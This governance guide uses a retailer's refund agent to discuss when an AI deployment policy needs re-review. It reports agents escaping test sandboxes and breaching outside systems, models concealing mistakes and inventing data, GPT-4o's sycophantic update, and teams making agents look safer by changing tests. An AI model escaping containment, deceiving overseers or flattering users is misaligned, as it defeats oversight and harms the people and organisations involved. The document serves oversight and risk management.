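The case is weak evidence that written triggers work, because a break-in at another company, followed by worldwide publicity, would have led to a review whether or not a document required one. The case is much better evidence that small signals need a trigger, because three of them led to no review.

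### Would a calendar have done better?

OpenAI has promised to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least every twelve months, counting from the dates when California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice took effect. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so an assessment was due by 1 January 2027, about four and a half months after the August announcement.

The European date is less certain. If OpenAI counts from 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, an assessment was due by 2 August 2026, two weeks after the alert that finally led to a full investigation. In that case, the schedule would have prompted a review almost as soon as the incident did. Neither date is enough to compare the two triggers, however, because the promised assessment covers the Governance Framework, while the announced changes concern the Preparedness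 Framework.

OpenAI published the Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, two days after an agent first gained forbidden internet access. The document lists isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections among the company's safeguards. A scheduled review that week would probably have approved that safeguard unless the team that had seen it fail took part. Scheduled reviews therefore still depend on reviewers knowing about such failures.

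### Reporting deadlines

Frontier AI laws set deadlines for developers to report incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These laws apply to large developers of frontier models, so the retailer would have to set its own deadline.

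New York and California set deadlines for reporting what happened to an authority, but neither deadline requires anyone to decide whether the policy is still adequate. If both deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face incident and run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. It announced the change to its framework on 18 August and published its technical findings on 26 August, so reports filed on time could have contained few of the findings that a re-review needs.

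Reporting deadlines can help with reviews because they make someone write down the basic facts while people remember them. But people may feel that the work is done once they file the report. A retailer's incident form could avoid this by requiring separate deadlines and signatures for the report and the policy re-review.

A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

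An incident can trigger a review only once someone with the authority to order one learns of it, so any delay in telling them lengthens the time the policy is out of date. Regardless of when OpenAI's own staff found out about the incident, the Australian government had nothing to act on for at least two months. If the refund agent's supplier took nine weeks to report a fault, the agent would handle 18,000 requests in the meantime.

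### Near misses

The drawback of an incident trigger is that it fires only after someone has been harmed. In July, the harmed party was Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Near misses can prompt a policy review earlier.

The worst failures are also rare. Suppose a flaw in the retailer's policy causes a serious loss in one refund request out of 100,000. At 2,000 requests a week, the first loss would come after 50 weeks on average, and there is about a 35% chance of a whole year without one. A review triggered by that loss would come little sooner than an annual review. If the same flaw caused ten near misses for every loss, the first near miss would come after about five weeks on average. The ten-to-one ratio is invented. Near misses also help only if they have the same cause as the serious loss. A hundred refunds that are wrong by a few cents would not help reveal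 a flaw that lets one customer collect on four orders.

Knowing what prevented the harm helps a retailer decide whether a near miss calls for a re-review. If the payment system blocks a $130 refund, the safeguard has worked, and the retailer needs a re-review only if such blocks become frequent. If the agent pays too much and the customer sends the money back, only luck prevented a loss, and the retailer should treat the event as if it had lost the money.

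OpenAI now investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and searches for failures without waiting for staff to report them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the November publication. The article also says that on 20 September an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

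No serious harm seems to have followed, yet the response was far stronger than on 27 June. One reason may be that, since August, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff could let the evaluation run without having to show this. The new rule may not have worked perfectly, since OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work on 20 September, although that alert may not have been of the most serious kind.

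### Incidents at other companies

An organisation can also learn from harm that happened elsewhere. In the weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had broken into real systems during tests. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) links to coverage of Anthropic's case, which involved three companies. One developer's incident may have prompted the others to look for similar ones, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

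OpenAI's Governance Framework lists incidents elsewhere in the industry among the factors for assessing the framework. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer answered yes when asked whether it used incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks, but this doesn't show that anyone changed a policy as a result.

A retailer would waste time by doing a full re-review after every published incident. A quicker first step is to test whether its own agent fails in the same way. If customers fooled another shop's agent by splitting one claim into several, a clerk could try the trick in a test account within the hour. The retailer would need a full re-review only if the trick worked, or if nobody could explain why it had failed.

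OpenAI used a similar method in July 2026. It recreated a small set of its own earlier incidents in which a model had misbehaved and ran the model again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. This is a good test of a repair, but safeguards built with known incidents in mind are likely to do well on those incidents.

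Outsiders can recreate an incident only if the developer describes it, and the description may come late. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest of six cases disclosed in September had happened the previous October. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

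### Events that nobody reports

Research on drug safety has measured how much a voluntary reporting system can miss. Regulators rely partly on doctors and other health workers to report suspected side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many cases went unreported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. Even in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

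A rate like that would cancel out the advantage of near misses. If the refund agent had a near miss every five weeks and staff reported 6% of them, the first report would arrive after about 83 weeks on average, which is longer than the wait for an actual loss. The drug figure may not apply to AI agents, because their actions leave logs and a doctor's suspicion does not. But it is still a good reason to rely on those logs wherever possible. The payment system, for example, records a blocked refund even if the head of customer service doesn't report it.

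Nobody appears to have measured a comparable rate for AI incidents. Fortune counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). A month later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and staff may have reported many unpublished cases internally. The gap is a reason to doubt that the public record is complete, but it is not an estimate of under-reporting.

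Unlike drugs, AI agents can misreport what they did. Fried and Sabin describe cases in which models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. A retailer whose agent runs on that model should treat this disclosure as a trigger for review if any part of its policy relies on the agent's own account of its actions.

### The pull of the last event

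After an incident, people tend to prepare for the same one again. A retailer whose agent made a repeated payment over a coat, for example, might spend months watching for repeated payments while customers learn to send convincing photographs of damaged goods.

In August, OpenAI warned that future incidents might not resemble the last one. This happened in September, when the agent got out by a different route from the one used in July. Repairs to the earlier route did not prevent this, but monitoring across all such training detected the problem within minutes. One event is limited evidence, but it suggests that the broader changes were more useful than the specific repair.

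A reviewer can identify broader changes by starting with the assumption that failed and listing everything else that depends on it. At the retailer, the failed assumption was that checking each payment would limit the loss from each mistake. From there, the finance director can consider the customer with four orders, and then any other limit that the payment system applies to one transaction at a time, such as a limit on store credit.

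## Changes in what the agent is allowed to do

Someone at the retailer decides on every change to what the agent may do, so the retailer can review each change before it takes effect, while the policy is still accurate. It couldn't do this with the coat incident, which nobody planned. Engineers call this kind of review change management. It is difficult because a team may change its agent every week, and only a few of those changes need a fresh look at the policy.

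### From a request to a decision

Change management usually starts with a written description of what will be different, for how long, and how to undo it. Someone then checks whether the change could affect any of the reasons for thinking the system is safe. If it could, they grade it by how many of those reasons it affects and how much harm a mistake could do. Finally, an approver accepts the change, asks for tests, or refuses it.

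The description has to be specific enough for a screener to assess, such as "raise the refund limit from $100 to $250 until 6 January". A vague description like "improve the holiday refund experience" would pass almost any screen.

Screening is probably the weakest step. A change graded too low still gets some review, but one the screener dismisses gets none, and the screener is often the person who wants the change.

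### Chemical plants and the like-for-like test

In March 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, found a crack in the fifth of six reactors in a row. They removed the reactor and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. They drew the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated how its bent shape would behave under pressure. On 1 June the pipe gave way, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

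The US rule for hazardous chemical processes, 29 CFR 1910.119, is meant to catch changes of this kind. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before a change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reproduces the rule's text.

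The rule exempts "replacements in kind", meaning replacements that meet the original design specification. A new fifth reactor built to the old specification would have been exempt, but the temporary pipe would not. This check is quick because an engineer only has to compare the new part with the specification.

Exempting replacements in kind works less well for a language model's instructions, because the model may respond differently to a reworded sentence even when its meaning is the same. The retailer should therefore exempt only exact copies, such as the same model, instructions and tools running on another server, and test every other change.

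The requirement to say how long a change will last is easy to copy. If the $250 holiday limit has an end date in the payment system, it will go back to $100 even if everyone forgets about it.

### Nuclear plants and the safety argument

Under the US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59, engineers compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the analyses that show it is safe. The version of the rule in force on 9 July 2026, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, counts additions, removals and modifications as changes. It also covers changes to "an evaluation that demonstrates that intended functions will be accomplished", so engineers must also review revisions to the safety reasoning.

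The operator may make a change without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. In plain terms, the operator needs prior approval if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either (four criteria);
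- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety argument.

If the operator makes a change without NRC approval, it must keep a written evaluation of why it did not need approval and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

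The criterion about methods matters a great deal for AI agents because a team can make an agent look safer by changing the test. NRC staff dealt with the same problem in 1997. According to NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, they concluded that an operator justifying a change had to analyse the plant before and after it with the same valid method. If the retailer's team rewrites the agent's instructions and its test cases in the same week, a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% may just mean that the new cases are easier. The team should run both versions of the agent on both sets of cases.

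The NRC adopted the current criteria in 1999 because operators had applied the earlier ones inconsistently. "More than minimal" still leaves room for judgement, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators support that judgement with risk calculations, such as the yearly frequency of reactor core damage, provided they also preserve safety margins and layers of protection. A second proposed change would give operators more freedom to update their methods, under an NRC-approved programme for checking models. The changes do not appear to be final, since on 28 October *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major one completed under the same presidential order.

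The retailer can already define "minimal" in dollars. It expects to lose $4,000 a week and will tolerate losing $5,000, so it might treat an increase of up to $200 a week as minimal.

### The EU AI Act and foreseen changes

The EU AI Act attaches new duties to a "substantial modification" of a high-risk AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The conformity assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements.

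A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If a different company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. But EU product guidance lets companies keep old tests for aspects the change does not affect.

High-risk uses include hiring, education and law enforcement, so these rules probably don't cover the refund agent. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives the rules' expected start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

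CERRE illustrates the test with a hypothetical retailer whose software ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of applicants' videos. CERRE thinks this would probably be a substantial modification. It is less sure about extending the original tool to every job the company advertises, or lowering the score needed to make the shortlist. The lower score could change who gets an interview without any change to the code or training data.

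CERRE suggests that regulators list the kinds of change that can affect risk. Its list covers the model, its tools and instructions, the safeguards, and organisational arrangements such as human oversight. Software teams are most likely to miss organisational changes, such as a clerk checking 20 decisions a week instead of 50.

This test has a weakness, because the provider writes the assessment that defines what it foresaw. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. A provider could describe its future plans so loosely that almost any later change would seem to fit. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, so there is nothing to compare a change with. An agent built on such a system might start doing high-risk work through its own choice of actions, without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

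### Approving changes in advance

A company that wants advance permission for future changes should have to say exactly what they are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for this in a predetermined change control plan for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits the plan with its first application and can then make the authorised changes without applying again each time (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

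FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The regulator thus reviews the method once instead of reviewing each resulting change. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

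The retailer could write a similar plan for adding languages:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes | Add Spanish, French and German, one at a time, with the same refund limit |
| Method | Test 500 realistic requests in the new language; go ahead only if the agent wrongly approves ten or fewer; have a clerk who reads the language check 50 decisions a week |
| Impact | The 2% claim now needs evidence for each language; total requests must stay below 2,500 a week |
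| Way back | Send requests in that language to a clerk if the weekly check finds four or more wrong approvals |

An agent with a true error rate of 4% would pass this test about 1% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% would pass more than 10% of the time, so the plan also needs the weekly check.

Advance approval suits changes that a team makes often, can test beforehand and can easily undo. Adding a language fits these criteria fairly well, but removing a person from a decision fits them badly, because a team can't learn from tests on past requests how customers will behave once they learn that no person is reviewing their requests. The finance director should also let the plan lapse at the next full re-review, since its estimate of the impact depends on the rest of the policy.

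### Grading six changes to the refund agent

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to agents into three tiers. Minor wording changes need only automated tests. New tool integrations and restructured instructions also need a colleague's review. Greater autonomy, new categories of tool, new models and altered safeguards need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

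These tiers are a vendor's advice, and AWS gives no data on how well they work, but they are a sensible start. They mostly cover technical changes and have no entry for a new group of users. The table below instead grades each change by how it affects the reasons behind the refund policy. A "light" review needs only tests and a colleague's approval, a "targeted" review re-examines the affected claims, and a "full" review re-examines the whole policy.

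| Proposed change | Effect on the policy's reasons | Grade | Before it goes live |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording for polite refusals | Probably none | Light | Rerun the launch tests |
| Spanish as well as English | No evidence yet for the 2% claim in Spanish | Targeted | Test in Spanish; find a clerk who can check the decisions |
| Write access to the customer database | Makes possible a kind of mistake that the policy never considered | Full | Restrict the agent to a few fields; keep a log that can reverse its edits |
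| Limit raised from $100 to $500 | Raises the expected loss from $4,000 to $20,000 a week | Full | Refuse without much stronger evidence of accuracy |
| Trade customers as well as shoppers | Larger orders and unfamiliar claims; more requests | Targeted | Test on past trade requests; recalculate the expected loss |
| No human sign-off above $100 | Removes the ceiling on a single mistake | Full | Refuse, or set a new ceiling and test it |

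The wording change counts as light only because of its content. An equally short edit, such as adding "be generous to loyal customers", would change who gets money and need at least a targeted review. AWS puts a wording change in its lowest tier only if the edit can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. The retailer can't be sure of that until it has run the tests, so it should run them before assigning the final grade.

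When the agent gets write access, the retailer needs to ask the nuclear rule's question about new types of accident. Until now the worst outcome was a wrong refund, which the retailer measures in dollars. An agent that can edit records could replace a customer's address with a fraudster's, and the next parcel would go to the wrong house. The $5,000 weekly limit doesn't cover this harm. A rollback would restore the agent's old permissions but wouldn't correct the addresses, so the retailer needs a separate way to undo edits.

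With a $500 limit, the retailer would keep its losses within $5,000 a week only if the agent wrongly approved no more than 0.5% of requests. The clerk's weekly sample of 50 would then contain a wrong approval about once a month, so the clerk would need many months to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. This assumes that every wrong refund costs the full limit. If most false claims in the log are for cheap items, the true loss would be smaller, although a higher limit might attract more expensive claims.

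The team will probably defend removing the sign-off by pointing out that the clerk nearly always agrees with the agent. That could mean the agent is accurate, or that the clerk has stopped checking the claims. The finance director can find out by adding 20 known false claims to the clerk's queue. If the clerk catches 18 of them, the sign-off is a working safeguard. If the clerk catches two, the sign-off isn't protecting much, but the retailer should have a better check in place before removing it.

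Changes that only narrow an agent's powers can usually take effect without waiting for review. If fraud suddenly increases, the head of customer service should be able to cut the limit to $50 at once and explain it afterwards. But a lower limit will send more requests to clerks, who may start to approve them by reflex.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the retailer makes six changes in a year, each adding $200 a week to the expected loss. Each change passes the screen for minimal increases, but together they raise the expected loss from $4,000 to $5,200 a week, which is more than the retailer will tolerate.

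If the screener compares each change with the agent as it was last month, the baseline moves every time a change passes, so small changes can add up. The nuclear rule has a version of this problem. When an operator assesses a new change, it must treat the safety report as already including the changes it evaluated earlier. This keeps the description accurate, but it also means several minimal increases could accumulate. Operators send summaries to the NRC, which give the regulator a chance to notice the accumulation.

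In one real example, the FDA's 510(k) route lets a manufacturer bring a medical device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may itself have reached the market the same way. DePuy used this route for a metal-on-metal hip implant, the ASR, without a clinical trial. The company recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and too many had needed replacement. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's chain of comparisons back more than five decades.

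Each comparison in such a chain can be reasonable even if the last device has little in common with the first. In the hip case, a full review might still have missed the fault, since a trial could have been too short to reveal it. But the route never required anyone to assess how much the design had changed in total.

A change to one system can also affect others that use its output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and passes its scores to others that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The supplier updates the first system under a plan approved in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The other systems now receive scores unlike those in their tests, so they may perform worse even though they haven't changed. The retailer would face this problem if its refund agent passed notes to a second agent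 that decides which customers to investigate for fraud.

The remedy is to measure every change against the last full review. The retailer needs a current description of the agent, to show what is running, and a frozen copy of the policy as the finance director last approved it in full. Each change request then lists every change since that copy and gives the new total expected loss. In the example above, the fifth change would use up the last of the $1,000 margin, and the sixth would require a full re-review before it went live.

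Changes can also combine to create risks that a dollar total would miss. Adding Spanish, adding trade customers and granting write access might each pass review alone, but together they would let the agent edit a business customer's record based on a Spanish letter that no clerk can read. The retailer could require a full re-review after, say, three targeted changes, whatever their individual effects. Three is a guess, and the retailer should raise it if those reviews keep finding nothing or lower it if they keep finding serious problems.

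The frozen copy should be replaced only after a full re-review. If a targeted review of Spanish also resets the baseline for the refund limit, the limit can gradually rise again from its new level.

### Whether outside approval makes changes safer

All this review takes time, and software companies have some evidence on whether it helps. The best-known study is *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) by DORA, a research group that studies how companies build and release software. DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people about their organisations and grouped the organisations by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and how many changes caused a failure.

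Respondents whose formal process required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no link between formal approval and a lower share of failed changes. It suggested that slow approvals lead teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier, and its data supported this explanation.

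The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a process that causes delays will push a team towards the bottom group even if it does no other harm. The survey also can't establish whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, which would link approvals with failures even if the approvals helped. Respondents from companies with more than 5,000 employees had lower performance overall, and such companies tend to have both heavy approval processes and tangled software.

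The finding on failed changes is more relevant to safety, and earlier data support it. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate* in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. The book found no correlation between outside approval and the share of failed changes in surveys from 2014 to 2017. Those surveys belong to the same research programme, so they are not an independent check. DORA's guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 results.

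Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) similarly associates the most effective change management with automated testing and less manual approval. Both companies sell automation, and this survey can't show cause and effect either.

According to King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed records from a sample of financial firms covering more than a million technology changes they made in 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency ones.

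Firms' advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that the boards at some firms had rejected none. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the regulator suspected that boards might be coordinating changes more than checking their safety. But a high approval rate could also mean that teams drop their worst proposals, or prepare the others better, because they know a board will read them.

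In the FCA's figures, major changes were individually riskier, but most incidents followed changes that firms had not classed as major. Major changes caused about 2,600 of roughly 13,800 incidents, or less than a fifth. A retailer that gives small changes a lighter review still needs to test and monitor them.

### What an independent approver is for

These studies mostly measured whether changes broke the service. A $500 refund limit could go live without causing an outage and still lose the retailer $20,000 a week. The automated tests would confirm that the payment system now accepts refunds of $500, as the team asked. Someone also has to decide whether the new limit is good for the retailer. The head of customer service is not the right person to decide this alone, because they want a shorter queue.

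DORA agrees that no single person should control a change from start to finish, and recommends review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated limits. It still leaves approval boards a role in decisions that trade speed against business risk. Raising an agent's refund limit or removing a human sign-off is such a decision, but rewording a refusal is not.

The evidence therefore supports keeping the finance director out of routine edits, but not out of decisions about the agent's powers. None of these surveys measured what happens when companies let agents do more with less outside approval, so the main argument for an independent approver is the conflict of interest.

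Grading makes this practical. A full re-review of every weekly change would take 52 working days a year. If 44 of the changes get a light review of ten minutes each, five get a targeted review of a quarter of a day each, and three get a full one-day review, the total is a little over five days. The finance director would see at most eight proposals a year and would have time to read them.

The team also needs to know the rules in advance. In DORA's survey, people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top-performing group. This is another correlation, but a one-page list of graded examples takes little work to write. The list should also name a backup approver, because AWS warns that teams may bypass or drop a change that waits several days for someone who is away. AWS would let low-risk changes go ahead automatically after such a delay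 and send riskier ones to the backup. If the finance director is on holiday, the request to raise the limit should go to another executive, and the limit should stay at $100 until that person answers.

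## Updates to models, tools and other upstream components

The finance director can refuse a request to raise the refund limit, but the supplier can change the model without asking anyone at the retailer. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, points out that a supplier's release is not a change event inside the deployer's organisation, so ordinary change control does not detect it. Because nobody submits a change request, the retailer has to build its own trigger for a review.

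### How an agent changes while its owner does nothing

The table shows the main routes by which an upstream update could reach the refund agent.

| Change | Does the supplier give notice? | Can the retailer delay it? | How can the retailer detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Usually | Yes, if it has fixed the version it uses | Compare version names; rerun tests |
| Retired model | Yes, with an end date | Only until that date | Read the notice |
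| Altered safety filters or serving systems | Often not | Rarely | Send the same test requests every day; watch for more refusals |
| Changed tool description or service | Varies | The description, if the retailer keeps its own copy; the service, usually not | Compare the text daily; make test calls |
| New retrieved data | Often not | Yes, if the agent reads an approved copy | Compare the documents with that copy |

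A tool description is the text a model reads to work out what a tool does and when to use it. Suppose the refund agent tracks parcels with a delivery company's tool, and the company adds a line to the description: "Treat parcels with no scan for three days as lost." The tool works as before, but the agent may start refunding parcels that are merely late.

Retrieved data can come from inside the retailer. If the agent looks up the returns page on the website, and the marketing department adds the words "no-quibble refunds" to it, the agent may grant refunds more readily. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists retrieved documents, model versions and prompt templates as things that can alter behaviour without any visible change to the application's code.

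### What suppliers tell their customers

Suppliers announce model retirements because customers' software would otherwise stop working. They are less reliable about announcing changes to a model that stays in service. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, gives the example of a travel assistant that has always listed non-stop flights first, as instructed. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores the instruction. No error appears, and the company notices weeks later, when customer satisfaction scores have fallen.

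Sometimes even the supplier doesn't know that a model's behaviour has changed. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to InfoQ (2025), this decline at first looked like normal variation, but it was caused by three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

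Two studies have measured how often hosted models change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers serve their models, and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the first token of its answer. Because these probabilities vary from one request to the next, they looked for lasting shifts in the averages. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

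When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. One of those two, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware, so some of the 37 detected changes may have made no difference to customers.

The later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. These were mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. In one case the supplier, Together AI, had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. Together AI recorded this in its public changelog, but a customer's software would have kept requesting the old name, so a daily comparison of version names would not have caught the change.

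The retailer should therefore ask for a notice clause in its contract. The clause could require the supplier to email a named person before any change to the model, its filters or its tools, and to describe the change and its known limitations. A small customer may not get such terms from a large supplier, but it can still have someone read the changelog every week.

### How much updates alter behaviour

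The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, and half of them were prime, so its accuracy was close to chance. It had stopped working through the steps, although the prompt asked for them. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

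*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) wrongly cites this study as a case of drift without a version change. OpenAI offered both dated versions at the same time, so a customer could have stayed on the March version.

More recent studies measure safety, and their results are mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. Forty scenarios are too few to make most of these comparisons conclusive, and the paper's argument relies mainly on the Grok and GPT families, where misconduct rose.

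*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two generations of four model families and found that attacks succeeded more often against the newer Claude and GPT models. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that violations fell steadily with release date in the same two families. Both findings can be right because the papers tested different things. A retailer can't use either one to predict whether the next version will approve more false claims.

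Some evidence also suggests that model behavior is stable across updates. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models in the same family resemble each other more than they resemble models in other families, even across generations. For example, Llama 2 refused 6.62% of harmless requests, and Llama 3.1 refused 8.61%. Although that difference of two percentage points is small in the study, it is about four times the refund agent's safety margin, which is the half point between 2% and 2.5%.

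Asking the new model whether it will follow the rules is no substitute for a test. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same persona, memory and rules and ran 5,760 compliance tests across 12 regulated fields. Every model claimed full compliance, but their decisions under pressure differed, and only some swaps from one model to another changed the agent's behaviour significantly.

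### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A supplier's own review can miss a serious change in behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

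OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before release. Automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update.

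The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then changed its release review so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws could block a release, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates and state their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

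A retailer should worry most about the user trial, because a refund agent that becomes more agreeable will approve more false claims, and customers will rate it highly for doing so.

### Pin the version

The retailer first pins the version, which means asking the supplier for a specific dated version of the model instead of whichever is newest. A new release then has no effect until the retailer adopts it, so the retailer can run its tests before switching.

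The retailer also has to pin the software around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic describes three changes in March and April 2026 that affected its coding agent and its toolkit for building other agents. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Direct access to the models was unaffected. A company that had built an agent on the toolkit could have pinned the model throughout and still ended up with a worse agent. It would also have needed to pin the toolkit and set the amount of reasoning itself.

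Customers can't be sure that a pinned model version will stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in one dated GPT-4o version between June and December 2025. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the same dated version to judge other models' work, and found a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 but none in eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update. That may be right, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce an effect of exactly zero in every run.

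Checking the pin is cheap. The probability method would cost about $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the probabilities it needs. The 2026 method needs only the model's answers and costs about $2.20 a year at the same prices. It looks for short prompts for which two first words of the answer are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model will then noticeably change how often each appears. An alarm from either method should lead the retailer to rerun its tests, but does not justify a full re-review by itself, because both methods can pick up changes that no customer would notice.

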